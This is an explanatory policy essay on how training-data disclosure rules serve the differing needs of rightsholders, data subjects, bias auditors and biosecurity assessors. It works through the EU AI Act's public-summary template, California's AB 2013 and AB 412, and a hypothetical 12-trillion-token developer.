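# Conflicts Among the Purposes of Training-Data Disclosure

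## What is a training-data disclosure regime, and what is it for?

A training-data disclosure regime is a set of rules about what an AI developer must reveal of the data it used to train a model, to whom, when and in what form. The European Union and California have put such rules into law, Japan has adopted a voluntary code, and the British government has yet to decide. Most people who want disclosure ask for "transparency", but they mean different things by it. They include novelists who suspect that a firm copied their books, people whose personal details appear on scraped web pages, auditors looking for bias, scientists, rival firms, and specialists who want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

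### What goes into a model

Training data is all the material a developer uses to train a model, at any stage. For a language model, the first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Smaller, more selective rounds, usually called fine-tuning, then teach it things like following instructions or declining certain requests. EU law covers all these stages, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which contains the form developers have to complete. Documents that a finished model only looks up while answering a question are mostly not covered, because the model does not learn from them.

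Much of the material comes from public datasets, which are collections that someone else compiled and put online for anyone to download, such as the copies of the web that the Common Crawl project releases. Material that is free to download may still be subject to rights, and the terms of some collections forbid training. Some public datasets don't contain the works themselves. LAION, a collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, consists of text and the web addresses of pictures, so users have to download the pictures themselves. Yacine Jernite explained this in 2023 in *Training Data Transparency in AI*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

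Developers also run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. They license collections from publishers and other owners, and they acquire other private datasets from intermediaries without a licence from the people who own the works. User data includes what people type into the company's chatbot, and may also come from its mail service or social network. Synthetic data is the output of another AI model. Engineers call it distillation when a developer uses such output to train a new model to imitate an existing one. Some material fits none of these categories, such as books the company scanned itself or examples that paid workers labelled.

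A single newspaper article can reach a developer by nearly all of these routes. It may be in a public dataset, in the developer's own crawl, in material licensed from the newspaper, and in a chat where a user pasted it. A developer can therefore truthfully deny having crawled the newspaper's website and still have trained on the article.

### Why a finished model does not give the answer

Disclosure laws are needed because outsiders cannot reliably work out what a model was trained on by examining the finished model. Training uses documents to adjust a very long list of numbers, and only some of the text can be recovered from the result. A model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, and deliberate attempts to extract training text recover only part of it. A model also sometimes produces,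 word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. An outsider therefore cannot conclude that a text was left out of the training data because the model fails to reproduce it, and even an exact copy is not quite proof that the text was included.

Statistical tests help a little in checking what a model was trained on. An examiner can compare the probability the model assigns to a given document with the probabilities it assigns to documents it cannot have seen, and a large gap suggests that the document was in the training data. But the examiner must already have the document, and nobody can test for everything a developer might have left out, so Shen and colleagues regard the completeness of a disclosure as very hard to verify. Tests also cannot show whether the people in a dataset consented to its use or what the workers who labelled it earned, because these facts leave no trace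 in the model. Outsiders depend on the developer's records for them, and on its willingness to open those records.

### Four choices

Rules that draw on those records differ in what the developer reveals, who receives it, when, and what anyone does to check it.

A developer can publish a description of its training data, such as "mostly web pages, some of them under copyright", or release the data itself. A middle option is to answer membership queries, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a particular item was in the training data. The developer can disclose to everyone or only to some people. For example, ROOTS, the text collection used to train the open language model BLOOM, is available in full only on request, for specific research needs.

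The timing of a disclosure limits what its readers can do with it. In the EU, a developer must publish its training-data summary by the day the model goes on the market, when training is already over. An author or patient who learns from the summary that the model was trained on their data is too late to keep it out of that model, and Hugging Face describes editing information inside a trained model as an open research problem. They can still influence only the next version.

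In the EU, the AI Office checks developers' compliance. It is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Its staff may check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but they will not go through the works one by one or check whether the developer used specific content. A complete but inaccurate summary could therefore probably pass inspection. A developer who breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

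### What people want the information for

Copyright enforcement gets most of the attention among the purposes of disclosure. A rightsholder, a person or company that owns copyright or a related right in a work, can hardly sue over a use or charge for it without knowing that it happened. Disclosure also matters for opt-outs in the EU, where developers may mine publicly accessible works unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable way. Owners have little reason to make such objections if they cannot see whether developers respect them. Disclosure does not settle whether the training was lawful. Shen and colleagues concede that knowing about the training will not protect the author if courts hold that it was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

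The second purpose is data protection. European law gives data subjects, the people whom personal data is about, a right to have that data corrected or erased. Jernite considers deleting data from the dataset more reliable than trying to alter a trained model, but people must know what the developer has gathered about them before they can ask for its deletion.

Bias auditors want to know whom the training data leaves out or misrepresents. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training, or can introduce bias through bad design even when the data is good. A data audit therefore provides some evidence about the model, but the auditor still has to test it.

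Researchers have many uses for training data, such as checking whether it included the questions of a standard test, which would make the model's score on that test a poor measure of its ability. Disclosure also has competitive uses. A company may want to know whether a rival distilled its model, and customers may want to know whether a supplier trained on their data. Another purpose is dangerous-capability assessment, which examines whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. An assessor would like to know whether the developer trained on the relevant technical literature or removed it beforehand.

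The Commission expects a single public document to serve most of these purposes. The Commission's notice lists five groups of interests in paragraphs 8 to 12.

| Paragraph | Whose interests | What the public summary should make easier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Rightsholders | Finding out what content developers used, and enforcing rights in it |
| 9 | Data subjects and consumers | Exercising rights under data protection and consumer law |
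| 10 | Companies that build products on the model | Judging how diverse the data is, to avoid discrimination and respect different languages and cultures |
| 11 | Researchers and the public | Evaluating a model's limitations and the risks that come with its data |
| 12 | Users and competing companies | Seeing whether a model learned from other models or from user data, and avoiding lock-in |

The European Commission gives more weight to rightsholders' interests than to the others. It writes that transparency "should" help rightsholders and that they need the information, but it uses "may" in the opening sentence of each of the other four paragraphs. The recital of the AI Act on which the notice is based has the same emphasis, since copyright holders are the only interested party it gives as an example.

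The list does not name dangerous-capability assessment. The closest item is in paragraph 11, where the Commission hopes that academic institutions will look into "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". That phrase could cover biological weapons, but it seems more likely that the drafters thought the subject belonged elsewhere, because a separate article of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and loss of human control among those risks. A small exclusion in the form fits this reading. Developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but that section does not cover the data they selected to make the model more capable, which is one of the first things an assessor would ask about.

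### From datasheets to statutes

Researchers began describing datasets in standard documents before these laws existed, as a matter of good scientific practice. They proposed several formats, including data statements, datasheets, dataset cards and data nutrition labels. A typical one records where the data came from, whom it represents, how large it is, why it was collected and how it was processed. These formats work less well for very large datasets, since a few pages can convey only so much about billions of documents. The Pile, an open collection of text, partly addresses this with a separate datasheet for each major component.

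For a while, large developers documented their training data. DeepMind published datasheets with its Gopher and Chinchilla language models, and Google did the same with the first PaLM. Later, developers disclosed less. Google had released T5 in 2019 with a dataset that others could rebuild from published code, but its 2023 announcement of PaLM 2 described the training data in one sentence. OpenAI withheld everything about GPT-4's pre-training, and Anthropic published nothing about the data behind Claude. After a lawsuit brought up Meta's use of a collection called books3 to train the first Llama, Meta reduced its description for Llama 2 to a paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis. This account comes from Jernite at Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open datasets, but the examples are specific and consistent.

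The EU and California both passed training-data disclosure requirements in 2024, in the AI Act and AB 2013. Shen and colleagues think both laws owe something to the academic campaign for "nutrition facts" for AI, and that the history of food labels should worry the campaigners. American regulators proposed standard food labels in 1973. Random samples in 1994 showed that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Statements about training data are harder to verify than food labels, because a food inspector can have the product tested in a laboratory, while someone who doubts a statement about training data usually has nothing to test.

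The readership also changed. Datasheets were usually written for colleagues who wanted to use the dataset sensibly or judge whether a system suited a task, whereas someone reading a statutory disclosure may be preparing to sue its author.

### The position in late 2026

In the EU, developers have had to publish summaries of training data for new models since August 2025, and have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets on their websites, but assigns enforcement to no particular agency. Japan's government adopted a non-binding code on 25 August 2026 under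 which companies follow its principles or explain why they do not. Five companies filed on 26 October, the first possible day, according to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*.

The United Kingdom has no statutory duty to disclose training data, but ministers have not ruled one out. In a reply of 27 August 2026 to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government wrote that it was reviewing best practice on "input transparency" and that the review would inform its view of proposals for such a duty. It added that its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, had found support in the creative industries for greater transparency but different views on what information developers should provide. In a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee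 on culture and media, asked when the government would publish the review and which minister was now responsible for the subject.

### How purposes come into conflict

Sometimes two purposes require different details, and the details that serve one are of little use for the other. For example, a novelist wants to know whether the training data includes a particular book, while a bias auditor wants a large random sample of all the data.

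A sharper conflict arises when a detail that helps one purpose harms another. The exact address of a scraped page lets its author show that a developer copied it, but also leads strangers to whatever the page reveals about a named person's health. The people who built a public search tool for the ROOTS collection evidently saw this difficulty, since the tool shows users text snippets with potentially sensitive information blacked out.

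Purposes can also compete for limited space or enforcement effort. An official who spends a week checking lists of domain names for rightsholders can't spend that week on a company that misuses medical records. Shen and colleagues warn more generally that policing disclosure can draw resources away from policing worse practices. Space is also limited, at least in the EU, where the European Commission wants the summary to be simple and in narrative form. A fuller account of languages would help a bias auditor but lengthen a document that a data subject must also be able to read.

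These conflicts need different remedies. If two readers need different details, a developer can write two documents. If disclosing the detail itself does harm, more documents make the problem worse, and a regime has to restrict who sees the detail or find a way to answer the question without showing the data. None of these measures adds inspectors where there are too few.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers say the make-up of their training data qualifies. Protecting trade secrets is a limit on every purpose of disclosure, not a purpose itself. The AI Act requires the Commission to take this protection into account, which is one reason the EU requires developers to publish only a summary of their training data.

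## How much detail does each purpose need?

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer has to produce. At level 1 the developer writes a document about the data, and at level 2 it gives some kind of access to the data itself. They divide the two levels into five forms and ask which form each purpose needs.

### Five forms of disclosure

Level 1a, dataset information, covers what is in the data and what the developer did to it. This includes the number of items, the kinds of source, whether any of the data is personal, copyrighted or synthetic, and what the developer filtered out. Level 1b, supply-chain information, covers how the data reached the developer. This includes who collected it and when, whether people consented, the licences and contracts, the vendors, and what the labellers earned.

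Level 2a is membership access, in which the developer answers queries about whether a particular item, such as a web page, a book or a piece of code, is in the data. A looser version allows keyword searches or approximate matches. How well this works depends on how long and distinctive the submitted text is, and "membership" is hard to define. At level 2b, the developer provides part of the data, such as samples from each phase of training or the prompts it used to generate synthetic examples. At level 2c, the developer provides the entire dataset for at least one component of training, validation or testing.

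The levels are not quite cumulative, although their numbering suggests they are. Shen and colleagues note that full access would also give a reader what levels 1a, 2a and 2b offer. They leave out 1b, which makes sense because someone could read every document in a dataset without learning what the developer paid for it or whether the people in it consented.

They then match fourteen aims, in five groups, to the least disclosure that would serve each one.

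| Group | A description is enough (1a, 1b) | Needs membership queries (2a) | Needs a sample or all of the data (2b, 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Whether the data includes personal details; choosing products that avoid them | Whether one's own name or likeness is in it | – |
| Data quality | Whether collection was diverse; whether processing was careful; whether to trust predictions about someone like oneself | – | Whether the data is representative |
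| Copyright and terms of use | Whether the developer kept to licences; whether it kept to other companies' terms of use | Whether it used a given work | – |
| Valid tests of the model | Whether the developer removed test questions | Whether particular test questions are in the data | – |
| Data workers | Whether pay was fair; whether there was forced or child labour | – | – |

Ten of the fourteen aims need only a description, so laws that ask for descriptions seem able to serve most of them. But the other four include what an author, a data subject and a bias auditor most want to know. One or two of the aims in the first column also seem to need more than a description. For example, a 70-year-old farmer who learns that a model's data came from "books and web pages" still knows very little about whether to trust its predictions about farmers that age.

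The table gives the minimum detail that the person asking needs, and whoever checks the answer usually needs more. For example, an author needs a yes or no from the developer, but a regulator can confirm that answer only by looking at the training data.

### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. As of January 2026, none of the laws they examined required membership access, which people need to find out whether a developer used their personal details or their book. The EU AI Act has a similar gap for high-risk systems, such as those in health care. Article 10 requires their training data to be "sufficiently representative". An auditor would need a large random sample or the full dataset to judge that, but the Act's documentation duties require only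 descriptions.

The clearest case is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to state whether their datasets include anything under copyright. Google's answer, which covers products from Search to YouTube, is that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". No author can act on that answer. Almost any large collection of recent text includes copyrighted material, since copyright arises as soon as somebody writes something down.

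The bill that became AB 2013 first asked for "a description" of the data. Opponents objected that the duty was technically unrealistic, that its terms were unclear and that it endangered trade secrets, and legislators reduced it to "a high-level summary". They also let developers give the number of data points as a range. Legislators kept the bill's purposes, so the gap between those purposes and the detail required is at least partly a result of compromises made to pass the bill.

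Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the gap. Lawmakers can demand more disclosure, or researchers can find ways to verify claims without exposing so much. Shen and colleagues also suggest giving each law fewer aims, since a disclosure that addresses too many may confuse everyone.

Their table has no row for dangerous-capability assessment. An appendix adds three further aims (estimating environmental impact, helping new companies compete, and comparing models that generate extra data while they answer), but none of them is similar to assessing dangerous capabilities. An assessor's needs therefore have to be worked out from scratch, and an invented example makes that easier.

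### Twelve trillion tokens and four questions

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its crawlers collected 8 trillion from 5 million internet domains. Another 3 trillion came from public datasets, 0.5 trillion from licensed collections, and 0.3 trillion from users of its products. The remaining 0.2 trillion are synthetic. Publishing this breakdown would be a fair start on level 1a. Now suppose four people write to the developer.

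The first is a novelist who wants to know whether the developer used her book. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 90 million of this data, so no breakdown by category will show it. She couldn't find out from a list of all 5 million domains either. Her publisher's site may be listed but contain only the blurb, while the full text is on a domain she has never heard of or in one of the public datasets. She needs a membership query for each of her books.

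Learning that a model was trained on her book does not by itself give a novelist a legal claim. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of a disclosure bill, describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the judge held that training on books was fair use but downloading pirated copies of them was not. An American novelist therefore needs to know where the developer got its copy. A European novelist has to check whether the developer had lawful access to the work and whether the owner had opted out, two conditions that Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, take from EU copyright law. To check them, she needs to know the source and date of the copy, which are supply-chain facts.

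The second letter comes from a man who once described his illness on a health forum. If the forum is on the list of domains, he learns only that his post might be in the data, because a crawler may have saved some threads and skipped others. A membership query would tell him more, though it works less well for him than for the novelist. His post is forty words long, and a search for "I was diagnosed last spring" would return posts by thousands of strangers. He would have to supply his username or the exact wording, and the search would have to cover the public datasets too, since other people may have copied the thread.

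Besides confirmation that the training data includes his post, he needs the post's text and whatever the developer stored with it, sent only to him. As Warso and colleagues point out, European law also entitles him to see the data a company holds about him, and he could hardly use his right to correct that data without seeing it. He needs finer detail than the novelist does, but about a far smaller part of the data. Warso and colleagues think this sort of search is practicable because researchers have already built indexes of large training collections that people can search for names, addresses and phone numbers.

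An auditor who wants to know how well the model covers Maltese isn't looking for a particular document, so yes-or-no answers about whether a document is included don't help her. She would start with a count of Maltese tokens by source. A list of domains would be less useful, since many websites in Malta are in English. Suppose one document in 50,000 is in Maltese. If those documents are of average length, they add up to 240 million tokens. Even that much text could be mostly translated EU legislation with hardly any conversation, and she would have to read some of it to find out.

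A random sample, which Shen and colleagues prescribe for judging representativeness, would have to be enormous here, because she could expect only two Maltese documents among 100,000 drawn from the whole dataset. She would do better with a few thousand drawn at random from the documents that the developer's software labelled as Maltese. To find Maltese text that the software missed, she would also need a second batch from documents labelled as languages it might confuse with Maltese, such as Italian or transliterated Arabic.

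The biosecurity assessor also cares about something rare, but for her the proportion hardly matters. A few hundred specialised papers could affect the model's knowledge, yet be too small a share of the data to show up in a table of percentages. She would want to know whether the licensed 0.5 trillion tokens include life-science journals, which categories of technical literature the developer tried to remove before training, what criteria its filter used, and how much the filter let through. Most of this belongs at level 1a, under data processing, but in far more detail than any summary offers. To check the filter, she would need to run a set of known documents against the data, and she would probably want samples of what the filter removed and what it kept. She would still have to test the model, since she can't tell what it can do with a paper just from knowing that the paper was in its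 training data.

The novelist, the patient, the auditor and the assessor could not use one another's answers. The novelist learns nothing from a count of Maltese tokens, and the auditor learns nothing from hearing that one novel is in the data. Reading the patient's post would not help the assessor. The novelist and the patient have the most similar needs, since both want to find one known text. But once the developer has found it, the novelist wants to know how it got there, while the patient wants to read it and perhaps have it removed.

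### Would the finest detail serve everyone?

A law that required the most detailed disclosure possible, and left each person to take what they need, might not serve every purpose, even leaving cost aside. The full dataset contains no contracts or consent forms. The patient can't search 12 trillion tokens on his laptop, and a developer that published them all would republish his post. A list of individual works might seem a reasonable compromise between a summary and the full data, but California has spent two years arguing over whether developers could produce one.

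Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 412 in February 2025, but it did not become law. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412* (2026), and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee then stopped it on 13 August, when the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) list it as "Held in Committee and under submission". The two-year session has since ended, so its supporters would need a new bill.

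The bill applied only to works that their owners had registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, and to certain sound recordings from before 1972. Its sponsors, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors, argued that artists have no way to learn whether a developer used a particular work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff agreed that AB 2013 doesn't help with this. They wrote that an artist who wants to know about one work has to file a lawsuit, and that many artists can't afford to sue some of the richest companies in the world. The staff added that two people can independently make similar pictures without infringing anyone's rights, so an illustrator who sees an AI image much like her own has to show that the developer had access to her work, and only the developer knows whether it did.

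#### The list

Until June 2026, AB 412 would have required something close to a full list of the registered works a developer had used. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes that version. Developers would have had to document every registered work they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify the others, and record who owned each one.

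The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, called this impossible. In a letter of 1 June, EFF (2026) explained that the Copyright Office offers no way to run mass automated searches that link works to owners. Photographers and newspapers often register works in groups, with little information about each item, and an owner can register a work after a developer has checked the register. Pictures on Flickr may or may not be registered, and someone can post an original story on a forum with no sign of who owns it. In a post three days later, EFF added that a software company can register its code without making it public, so a developer could not recognise the code even by checking the register.

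These objections are strong when applied to the list. If the invented developer's documents average 1,200 tokens, it has 10 billion of them. If software could clear all but one in a thousand, and a clerk needed five minutes for each of the rest, the clerk's work would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 years of one person's working time. The result would be out of date whenever someone registered another work. Large companies could perhaps pay for this, but EFF expected that small developers could not, and that the bill would therefore strengthen the companies it was aimed at.

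EFF is less convincing when it argues that artists don't need the information. It cites more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies as evidence that uncertainty about training data has not kept owners out of court. Those lawsuits show that some owners can sue. At the hearing on 8 June, Bauer-Kahan replied that Taylor Swift can afford to sue to find out, but the artists in the room could not (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

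#### The query

At that hearing Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that dropped the list and left owners only a right to ask whether their works were in the training data. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), an owner proves their identity and submits registration numbers. The developer then has 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies and tell the owner which works it found. An owner can ask about many works at once, but normally only once a quarter for each model. A developer that fails to answer can owe $1,000 for each day it is late, unless it corrects the failure within 30 days of a warning.

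In Shen and colleagues' terms, the amendments replaced a very long description with membership access. The bill also recognised the level above membership access, because it exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone can download for free. The amendments resolved EFF's main difficulty as well, because the owner now came forward with the work and the developer no longer had to find out who owned each of a billion documents.

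Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that such a search is feasible. He said engineers have had algorithms for spotting near-identical files since 1993, and storage companies sell products that do it. Bauer-Kahan described an earlier hearing where a non-profit group searched public training datasets for copyrighted images live and got results instantly. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a group that opposed the bill, answered that a test loose enough to catch altered copies will also produce false matches, and that no single method works for text, music and video alike. He has a point about scale, because a test that wrongly matches one pair of documents in a billion would still give about ten false matches when the invented developer searched its 10 billion documents for a single novel. But someone with the novel to compare could dismiss ten false matches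 in a few minutes.

The software industry raised its best objection on this point. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out in *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible* (2026) that a registration number leads only to a title, an author, a claimant and a date, so the developer doesn't get the text to search for. The Copyright Office issued more than 441,000 registrations in 2023 alone, and no database connects the numbers to the works. BSA (2026) had said in an earlier letter that such numbers almost never appear in a developer's data.

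Zhao and BSA can both be right, because Zhao showed that a computer can match two files, while BSA complains that the developer has only one of them. The bill partly addressed this by letting developers ask for any further information they reasonably needed, although they could not insist on a copy good enough to train on. An excerpt or a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the work) would probably have been enough. An earlier draft had provided for owners to send fingerprints, but the committee removed that provision and other technical requirements after industry complaints.

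BSA also objected that developers clean, replace and delete their data, and store it as tokens instead of documents. The point about tokens is weak for text, since software can generally turn them back into words. Deletion is a stronger objection, and privacy law sometimes requires it. But the bill told developers to search the datasets and records they "maintained", so they probably would not have had to reconstruct data they no longer had. The bigger problem is that a developer could have deleted its data and then truthfully reported that it found nothing.

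BSA had a stronger argument about who would have to answer requests. The bill covered anyone who substantially modified a model and used it commercially, which could include a hospital that had adapted one to write clinical notes. The hospital would have had to search only its own data, but it would still have needed a way to receive requests and someone to handle them.

So a complete list of works does not look workable, but a right to ask does if the developer keeps its data and the owner sends something to search for. Neither would have helped the other three correspondents much. The software that searches for the novel could search for the patient's forum post just as easily. But the bill gave him no right to ask because he had not registered the post with the Copyright Office, and hardly anybody registers forum posts. Even a right for everyone to ask would not have helped the auditor,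 because she has no text to send.

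## What does the EU's public summary of training content reveal?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025. Developers who release their models under open-source licences must also publish one, although the Act excuses them from some other duties. Developers do not have to list the works they used, and the Act gives authors no right to ask about a particular work, so EU lawmakers adopted neither of the options that Californians debated.

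### "Generally comprehensive", not "technically detailed"

Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, comes closest to defining "sufficiently detailed". It calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer therefore has to account for every kind of data it used, protected or not, but may do so in general terms, for example by naming the main collections and describing the rest in prose. A summary could comply with only two sentences on user data, but it could not leave user data out.

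The European Commission concludes that it cannot make developers identify individual works, because a document that did so would no longer be a summary. That is a natural reading of the recital, but under the same recital the summary is also meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights. To enforce hers, the novelist in the earlier example needs to know whether a developer trained on her book.

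The Commission varied the required detail by data source, so developers reveal the most about data that is already public and the least about data they license. It did this to protect trade secrets, though whether the make-up of training data legally qualifies as a trade secret is a separate question.

### Filling in the form

A modality is a kind of content, such as text, images, audio or video. The hypothetical developer with 12 trillion tokens would fill in the form roughly as follows.

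| Part of the form | What a developer has to give | The invented developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three ranges for each modality | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data in its modality; a general description of the others | Names of datasets above 90 billion tokens |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the modality | Yes, text |
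| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by size | 500,000 domain names and a description |
| User data | Yes or no, the services it came from, and the modality | Yes, with a line about its products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | One or more model names |
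| Other sources | A description in prose | None |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures taken to respect them | A paragraph |
| Illegal content | A general description of measures taken | A paragraph |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so a developer that trained on 2 billion tokens reports the same range as one that trained on 9 trillion. The middle range is 1 million to 1 billion for images, and 10,000 to 1 million hours for audio and video.

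Developers give one range for all their sources together, so a reader of the invented developer's summary could not tell that two-thirds of its data came from its crawlers and about 4 per cent from licences. The Commission deliberately keeps the exact mix secret because it regards how developers select and combine data as commercially sensitive.

#### Public datasets

The developer gives a name and a link for each large public dataset. The link is probably the most useful item on the form, because anyone with enough storage can download the dataset and search it without the developer's help. Finding something in the dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, because a developer that used only part of a dataset only has to describe its general approach to choosing that part.

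Because the 3 per cent threshold is relative, a large developer can leave out a dataset that a smaller one would have to name. The invented developer used 3 trillion tokens of public text, so it names only datasets above 90 billion tokens. It could leave out a collection of 200,000 novels, which would come to about 26 billion. A developer with 100 billion tokens of public text would have to name the same collection, because its threshold would be 3 billion. No developer has to name more than 33 public datasets per modality, since 34 could not each exceed 3 per cent of the total. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get under the threshold.

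A single dataset name can also cover many sources. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), written while the AI Office was drafting the form, warned that developers might give only high-level information about datasets assembled from several collections, and asked that they identify the origins of each. The final form does not require this. It also limits the list of domain names to pages crawled by the developer or someone working for it. If the invented developer had taken its 8 trillion crawled tokens from Common Crawl instead, it would not have had to list any domains, and its threshold for naming public datasets would have risen to 330 billion tokens. Readers could look through Common Crawl's own files, but they would not know which pages the developer had kept.

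#### Licensed and other private data

A developer that licensed half a trillion tokens of text would tick only two boxes on the form, "yes" and "text", and so would one that licensed a single magazine. The Commission requires so little detail because, it says, the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and already know about them. That is true of a publisher that signed a contract, but the category also includes deals with collecting societies and content aggregators, which license works on behalf of many owners, so a novelist may not have heard what her society agreed to. The Commission's reason also doesn't apply to readers who aren't rightsholders.

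The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but the form's section on licensed data has no field for a description.

If a developer acquired a private dataset without a licence from its owners, it names the dataset only if the dataset is publicly known. Otherwise, it describes the content in general terms, including whether the dataset contains personal data or copyrighted material. A developer can therefore leave a dataset of doubtful origin unnamed as long as the public doesn't know about it.

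#### User data and synthetic data

Developers answer two yes-or-no questions about user data, one about conversations with their AI models and one about their other products, and then describe the services in general terms. The form excludes data that business customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. It requires no personal information, and in the FAQ the European Commission refers readers to the developer's privacy statement for more detail.

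For synthetic data, the developer names the general-purpose models that produced it, with links to their summaries where available. If the developer used a model that is not on the market, including its own, it may also have to describe that model's training data. Otherwise, a developer could train a private model on material it did not want to disclose, use the output to train a public model, and report only "synthetic data". Using AI to clean data or caption pictures doesn't count as producing synthetic data.

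A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its developer reports only the data it added and refers readers to the original summary. That summary may not exist yet, because older models do not need one until August 2027, and even then it may have gaps if the developer explains why it could not recover the information. Developers who keep training a model on new data have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

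#### Opt-outs and illegal content

Developers describe how they respected copyright opt-outs, including which technical signals they or whoever compiled their datasets obeyed. They do not have to report how many owners opted out or how much material they removed as a result. They also state whether they have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access.

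It is less clear which other signals count. The Commission consulted on this from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, and later in 2026 it was still working towards an agreed list. Until the list is agreed, two developers can truthfully write that they respect opt-outs while obeying different sets of signals.

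The part about illegal content calls for a general description of tools such as blacklists, keyword searches and classifiers (programs that sort documents automatically). The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A published virology paper is none of these, even if it would help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers can use an optional box to report that they filtered out such papers, but they don't have to disclose that they kept them.

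### Ranking domains by size

The list of domain names is the most detailed part of the summary and has received the most attention from the Commission's critics. Developers rank the domains by how much content they took from each and publish the top 10 per cent. The hypothetical developer would list 500,000 of its 5 million domains.

The list probably covers most of the text, because websites vary enormously in size. If it covers 90 per cent, the 4.5 million unlisted domains would still supply 800 billion tokens. That is an average of about 178,000 per domain, which is more than the novelist's entire book. The developer could copy her complete novel from her own website, and her domain might still not appear on the list.

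Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A small firm that had crawled the same 5 million domains would therefore publish 0.02 per cent of them. The Commission wanted to keep the burden on small firms proportionate. But a firm has to measure all its domains to find the largest 1,000, and it may publish the list as a downloadable file, so a longer list would take little extra work. Perhaps the better argument for the limit is that a longer list would give rivals more information.

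Personal blogs, local newspapers and sites in less widely spoken languages are the most likely to be left off the list. The entries for some large sites are also hard to interpret, because developers list only names of the form "example.com". If a platform hosts a million blogs under one such name, a blogger there learns very little from seeing it on the list.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a more detailed inventory would leave out the decisions that shaped the data. Outsiders don't know how the big developers' crawlers discover new pages or which ones they fetch first, and Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. The EU form has a field for crawler behaviour, but the Commission's examples concern paywalls, passwords and robots.txt. A developer could fill it in properly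 without explaining how its crawler chooses pages.

### What the four correspondents learn

The novelist can check the list for her publisher's domain and for pirate libraries, which would tell her more. She can search the named public datasets, or have someone do it for her. Her publisher can use the crawler's name and the collection dates to check its server logs for visits, which might show that the crawler fetched the page with her book on it. None of this settles whether the book was used for training, but it gives a lawyer somewhere to start. If the developer's copy of her book came from a small or unnamed source, she learns nothing from the summary.

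The man who wrote about his illness may find the health forum on the list. If he deleted his post before the collection period began, the developer's own crawler probably did not collect it, although an older public dataset might contain it. He mainly learns from the summary which company to contact, and it can help him decide whether to request his data. He would still need to send that request to the developer, because the Commission's notice states explicitly that the summary does not replace the information he is entitled to under data protection law.

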